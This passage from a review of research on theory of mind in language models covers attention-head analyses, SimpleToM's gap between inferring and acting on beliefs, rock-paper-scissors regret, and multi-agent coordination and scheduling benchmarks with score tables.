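The right answer in each case is the old value. Each problem also has a version in which the new value is right, because Alice sees the truck move, the photographer takes the picture after the change, or the program only gives the list a second name, so any change shows up under both names.

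Sahin and colleagues mostly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and repeated some of the analysis on Gemma-2-27B. They ran a model on two versions of a problem, copied the output of one attention head (a component that carries information between words) from one run into the other, and measured how much this changed the answer.

One study found two largely separate groups of attention heads. One group, in the middle-to-late layers, detects whether a belief, a photograph or a copy no longer matches the world. The other, in later layers, retrieves the old or new value accordingly. The heads' effects on belief problems correlated with their effects on photograph problems at 0.76 and on code problems at 0.87, so mostly the same heads detect the mismatch in all three.

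In a stronger test, Sahin and colleagues took the difference in the model's activity between the mismatched and matched versions of one kind of problem, then added it to the model's activity while it worked on another kind. The table shows how far this shifted the answer, as a percentage of the shift when the difference came from the same kind of problem the model was working on.

| Problem the model was working on | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
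|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photograph | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

A signal from photographs changed the model's answers about Alice at least as much as a signal from other stories about beliefs. The weaker effects elsewhere in the table suggest that the mechanism isn't the same in every case.

Sahin and colleagues argue that the models don't recall memorised stories. They also found no sign that the models rely on machinery dedicated to beliefs, though they allow that such machinery may also exist. Their problems came from a few templates with only two possible answers, and they didn't test whether the same attention heads serve desires, intentions or beliefs about beliefs.

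*Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in two other model families, Pythia and OLMo. Disabling these heads harmed performance on belief tasks, while disabling random heads made little difference. This shows that the heads matter for beliefs, but showing that they are *only* for beliefs would require a comparison with tasks about something else, such as photographs.

### Does general machinery count against theory of mind?

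People seem to use some general mental processes too. Three-year-olds fail both the original false-belief task and its photograph version, which suggests that the two tasks draw on some of the same abilities. But the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region, generally responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, though not every study has found this. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence that people also have processes specialised for reasoning about minds.

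People may also rely partly on language statistics. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a way to test this. If a language model's word probabilities fully account for people's answers to a false-belief question, exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce theory of mind. If what the character saw still affects people's answers after those probabilities are accounted for, people must also be using something else, such as experience outside language or an inborn ability. In Trott and colleagues' study of 41 models, what the character had seen affected people's answers more than any model's, which suggests that people use more than language statistics.

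Finding a simpler cause for an answer doesn't necessarily rule out a mental explanation. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines the argument that it does, along with the argument that models can't have minds because their abilities break down too easily. It concludes that both are serious challenges but neither is decisive.

Kosinski also argues against the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who follows written instructions for answering messages in Chinese without understanding any Chinese, and concluded that a computer can't understand language either. Kosinski asks us to imagine replacing each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room in which someone follows instructions. None of these people understands Chinese, but if the whole behaves exactly as the brain did, he thinks it still understands Chinese and has a theory of mind. By the same reasoning, a head that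 only detects mismatches could be part of a system that understands beliefs.

This shows at most that simple parts are no obstacle, not that any current model combines them in the right way. Kosinski leaves that question to the reader.

The main problem with a mismatch detector is that it leaves out most of what distinguishes Alice from a photograph. Unlike a photograph, Alice can learn from a phone call that the truck has moved, guess that it moves every Tuesday, or decide that she isn't hungry. In a simple false-belief story, an observer can get the right answer by treating Alice as an old photograph of the street. But to predict whether Jason will cross the room, the observer has to combine his beliefs with what he likes and how far he is willing to walk.

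Sahin and colleagues' method could test whether a model does this with a single representation of Jason. Researchers could find the activity that encodes his belief about the box when the model predicts what he will do, and change it. If the model uses a single representation, the change should also affect how it explains his walk across the room and what it infers about his tastes. If only the prediction changes, the model is probably using separate methods that happen to give similar answers.

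## From judging a mind to acting on the judgement

Even a model with a single, consistent idea of what Jason thinks may not use it unless someone asks what he thinks. Benchmarks usually include such a question, but people rarely ask one. A user who wants help with an email to a customer doesn't add a question about what the customer already knows. The usual reading of a high score therefore also assumes that a model that can answer questions about a person will use those answers when the task is about something else. The Director Task already gave a reason to doubt this, since most of the models could often say which blocks the director saw but ignored this when choosing which block to move.

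### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this premise with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Nothing in the story says that Mary doesn't know about the mould. The reader has to infer it from the fact that nobody can see into a closed can. Each story comes with three questions:

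1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (She will pay.)
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The answers to the second and third questions depend on what Mary knows, but neither question mentions her knowledge. BigToM's action questions are easier in this respect because the story states whether Noor saw the swap.

Language models wrote 3,600 stories about ten kinds of situation, such as second-hand sales and locked phones. Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human annotators judged valid in every respect. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models they tested, where guessing would score 50%.

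| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Reasoning models did better on the third question, but their results on the second were mixed. GPT-5 scored slightly lower there than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and giving o1 more time to reason raised its score by only about one point.

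The scores on the third question are so far below chance that many models must have consistently chosen the wrong answer. Llama 3.1 405B called behaviour like Mary's unreasonable nine times in ten. It may have failed to account for the fact that she didn't know about the mould, or it may have interpreted the question as asking whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. The second question doesn't have this ambiguity, so the drop from the first question to the second is better evidence that models fail to use what they can infer.

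Even that drop is hard to measure exactly because SimpleToM has no true-belief controls. A model inclined to answer "no" will therefore do well on the first question. Stories in which Mary opens the can before going to the cashier would show how much of the 98 per cent comes from understanding what she knows.

### What a reminder changes

Gu and colleagues tried several ways of closing the gap, including asking for step-by-step reasoning and reminding the model of the first question and its own answer before asking the second or third.

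| Model and question | No help | Step by step | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, what will she do? | 49.5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, what will she do? | 58.2 | 57.2 | 89.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, what will she do? | 67.0 | 77.2 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o, was it reasonable? | 15.3 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, was it reasonable? | 10.0 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was it reasonable? | 24.9 | 39.4 | 84.1 |

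The reminder only repeats the model's earlier answer and adds no new facts about the story. Its large effect on the second question suggests that, without it, the models often failed to take Mary's ignorance into account, though they could draw the right conclusion from it.

One of GPT-4o's written answers shows how this happens. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o had to predict whether the neighbour would offer to help or would keep away and alert animal control. It reasoned at some length about the danger of a snake bite and chose animal control. The reasoning left out whether the neighbour could know about the snake, so more of the same reasoning wouldn't have helped.

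In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) compare two explanations for the gap. Models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to an action, or they may have it and fail to apply it. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on predicting what the person will do from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent. The score rose to 69.7 per cent when they also gave the model a little training on a related question, which they reversed before the next story.

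This only partly supports the second explanation. When Saxena and colleagues gave the model a solved example instead, its score for predicting what the person will do rose to 66.0 per cent, but its score for judging whether the action was reasonable fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. If the example had simply prompted the model to consider what people know, both scores should have risen. They also point out that an improvement doesn't prove the model already had the necessary knowledge, because examples and training can supply some of it.

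The size of the gap also depends on the method. Gu and colleagues had scored the same Llama model at 54.6 per cent on judging whether the action was reasonable, more than twice Saxena and colleagues' figure.

There is little evidence about newer models. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested two of the lighter models of 2026 on 891 SimpleToM questions in *Jev-ToM*. Across all question types, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67.0, while GPT-5 averaged 67.7 in Gu and colleagues' test. If a third of the questions were about awareness and GPT-5.6-Luna got all of those right, it got only about a quarter of the others right. The gap between awareness questions and the others therefore probably persists in some recent models. Nobody appears to have published separate scores for the three question types for the leading models of late 2026.

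### Noticing that someone's mind matters

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into two steps, which offers a way to understand the effect of the reminder. An observer first decides whether anyone's mental state matters to the problem, and whether to consider only what Mary thinks or also what Mary thinks the cashier thinks. The observer then works out what those mental states are.

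Wagner and colleagues argue that most benchmarks test the second step and give away the first. Asking where Sally thinks the marble is already tells the model to consider Sally's thoughts, leaving a logic problem. To support this, they asked models what order of belief each question in Hi-ToM and FANToM required. GPT-4o was nearly always right, which shows how much the questions give away. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is good at noticing when minds matter, since in Hi-ToM one can find the order by counting how often the word "thinks" appears.

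SimpleToM is a partial exception. Its question about awareness supplies the first step, but the model must take that step itself when asked what Mary will do. The reminder supplies the step again and recovers most of the lost accuracy.

A model can also get the first step wrong by looking for hidden beliefs where none matter. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini did better on stories about false beliefs but worse on stories about true ones, possibly because of this error. A good test of this step would therefore include both cases where someone's ignorance changes the answer and cases where it doesn't. Wagner and colleagues also recommend tests where the model takes part in an interaction, because people adjust how deeply they think about others during one.

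### Losing to a player who always picks rock

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and call most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models "broken". They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, believe, want or feel, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to others. By this definition, almost every benchmark for language models described so far tests literal theory of mind.

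They argue that when a child predicts that Sally will look in the basket, we assume the child can also use this prediction when playing hide-and-seek with Sally. We can't assume this about language models, whose explanations often have little to do with how they reached an answer. A test of prediction alone may therefore mislead us about a model, even if it is informative about a child.

They illustrate this with 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. If the partner always plays rock, the model should soon play paper every time. Riemer and colleagues measure how far it falls short with regret:

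$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t^{*}$ is the reward for the best response in round $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward the player got. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who wins every round has no regret, while one who plays all three moves equally often averages a regret of 1 per round. The third column of the table shows what the regret would have been if the player had always chosen the best response to its own predictions.

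| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly (%) | Regret per round, acting on predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7 | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Llama 2 predicted the partner's moves well but played only slightly better than random. Playing at random is the safest strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but it wastes the chance to beat someone who always plays rock. The distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained to imitate a reasoning model, predicted poorly but played almost perfectly, except when the partner's moves depended on its own, where it played badly.

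These results support the claim that a model can predict well without acting well. It is less clear whether they also show a lack of theory of mind, because adapting to a partner requires learning from earlier rounds and planning a response as well as understanding the partner.

Riemer and colleagues' follow-up tests support this objection. With a plain prompt, Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.444 per round. When they told it what the partner was about to play, its regret was still 0.238. Choosing paper against a partner who is known to be playing rock doesn't require theory of mind, so the remaining errors must have another source. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the model struggled to reason over a long prompt. Its regret fell to 0.153 when they also stressed that it should maximise its reward, and to 0.103 when they removed the list of payoffs as well.

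Success in this game isn't good evidence of theory of mind either, because the simple learning program did very well just by tracking past moves and rewards. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define functional theory of mind by what an agent achieves and don't require the agent to represent mental states.

"Broken" is therefore too strong a word for tests that claim only to measure how well a model predicts or explains behaviour, and Riemer and colleagues agree that literal theory of mind is enough for some uses. "Broken" is fairer when someone uses such a test to decide whether to trust a model to act for people. Some newer tests have models act on what a partner knows. For example, *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) presents EAST, a game in which two models must choose the same word without communicating.

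### Ruling out other causes

One way to address the objection about planning is to check that agents can complete a task when they have nothing left to infer. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, do this with household tasks for several agents, each of which has private information and can send only a few messages. They first run each task with all the private information revealed to every agent, and reject it if the agents still fail, because the difficulty must then lie in something like moving around the house.

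On the hard set of tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, though they averaged 45 per cent on questions about what the other agents knew. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets success in all three attempts against an average over single attempts. On single attempts, Gemini Pro completed 6.7 per cent of the hard tasks and answered 63.3 per cent of the questions correctly.

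The hard set also came from a process designed to produce tasks that leading models fail to complete, so low completion rates are expected there. Juneja and colleagues built the standard set with a process that favoured such tasks slightly less. On that set, Gemini Pro completed 39.2 per cent of the tasks but answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5 per cent on both measures. The size and even the direction of the gap between task completion and question accuracy therefore depend on how the tasks were chosen.

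### Giving the model the belief

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, published a more informative method in October 2026. They ran the same tasks twice, once leaving the model to work out what each person believed and once stating the correct beliefs in the prompt. If a model fails at a task on its own, two further tests then help to locate the fault:

| Can it state the belief when asked? | Does it succeed when given the belief? | Likely fault |
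|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Inferring the belief |
| Yes | Yes | Using the belief without being prompted |
| Yes | No | Turning the belief into a plan |
| No | No | Planning, and perhaps inference as well |

In the household tasks, a model coordinates two agents that must find objects and put them in the right places. The model reads everything that has happened, but each agent has seen only part of it. The model can give the agents assignments, have them exchange messages or send them to explore. A program checks whether the task was completed, so nobody has to judge the model's explanations. The table shows percentages, and each of the last two columns covers 40 tasks.

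| Model | Beliefs inferred correctly | Questions answered correctly, beliefs given | Tasks completed | Tasks completed, beliefs given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 49.3 | 100 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 60.3 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 62.8 | 100 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2 | 100 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 100 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7 | 100 | 95.0 | 100 |

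Qwen3.5 27B completed 30 tasks when the prompt listed the agents' beliefs, compared with 22 when it didn't. It had been failing some tasks because it hadn't worked out the agents' beliefs or hadn't considered them. The method can't fully separate those two causes, because listing the beliefs also hints that they matter. The ten tasks it still failed must have been difficult for some other reason.

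The smallest model, Qwen3.5 4B, answered all 218 questions correctly when given the beliefs but completed only 8 of the 40 tasks. The questions asked where a given agent thought an object was, so the prompt already contained the answer. The model was much worse at inferring beliefs. Its perfect score shows that it could read a stated belief and apply it to one simple choice, but it usually failed at whole tasks, which involve choosing what to do next, giving useful instructions and finishing within a limited number of steps.

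The 9B model's failures had even less to do with beliefs. In 35 of its 40 attempts, with or without help, it never gave either agent an assignment and mostly kept exploring.

Claude Opus 5.5 completed 95 per cent of the tasks although it got more than a quarter of the beliefs wrong. A task may depend on only one or two beliefs, so success doesn't show that the model understood everything an agent thought. The three leading models completed nearly all the tasks in both conditions, which leaves little room for a gap between inferring beliefs and acting on them. Yin and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so differences of one or two tasks could be chance. The leading models had reasoning switched on and the Qwen models did not, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

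### A calendar that hardly tests perspective

Yin and colleagues' other test seems to show a large gap in a leading model. Five people have to schedule five meetings, but only some of them learn that an appointment can't be moved. The model has to produce the best schedule from each person's point of view. Suppose Ben learns he can't make 2 p.m. and tells only Ana. Ana should propose 3 p.m., but Carl, who hasn't heard, should still propose 2 p.m.

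Claude Opus 5.5 correctly described what every person believed in all 455 cases, but only 67.9 per cent of its schedules were the best possible for that person. In a slightly smaller set of cases, its score rose from 69 to 77 per cent when Yin and colleagues stated the beliefs in the prompt, and to 84 per cent when they wrote them in symbols. Many of the remaining errors were schedules that worked but moved more appointments than necessary, or moved ones that were more disruptive to move. A model could make these optimisation errors just as easily with its own calendar.

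High scores on this test are also hard to interpret. Yin and colleagues found that the best schedule given all the facts was also the best from the individual's point of view in 466 of 485 cases. A model that schedules well could therefore score 96 per cent while ignoring what anyone believes. In the other 19 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right, Qwen3.5 27B got 13, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each, and the two smaller Qwen models got none. These cases are the test's best evidence of whether a model uses another person's perspective, but they come from only six scheduling problems.

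### When acting is no harder than answering

In a direct comparison, the gap between answering and acting has disappeared for one model. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) changed the Sally–Anne task so that the model had to make Sally believe something, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, instead of saying what she believes. For each task, they also wrote a story in which the goal had already been achieved and asked the model about the beliefs in it. The table shows the percentage of 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed in each version. To pass the question version, a model had to answer every question about the story correctly.

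| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

Three of the models did far worse when they had to act, as Riemer and colleagues would expect. GPT-5 did about equally well at answering questions and at acting, and it was the only model to do better than people at acting. Its failures at one were only weakly related to its failures at the other. It failed at acting in 27 per cent of the tasks whose questions it got wrong, and in 18 per cent of those whose questions it got right. A test made up only of questions would therefore have underrated GPT-5 on some tasks and overrated it on others.

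GPT-5's result on this test doesn't contradict its poor result on SimpleToM. Slater and colleagues' instructions specify which beliefs the model has to produce, so it doesn't have to infer that beliefs matter. In SimpleToM, the model has to infer, without being prompted, that Mary doesn't know about the mould.

A test of unprompted use could combine the two approaches. For example, a researcher could ask an assistant to write to a colleague who needs a file that has been moved to another folder. In half of the cases the colleague was away when the file was moved, and in the other half she moved it herself. The request would never mention whether she knows where the file is. A good assistant would tell her about the new folder only if she had been away.
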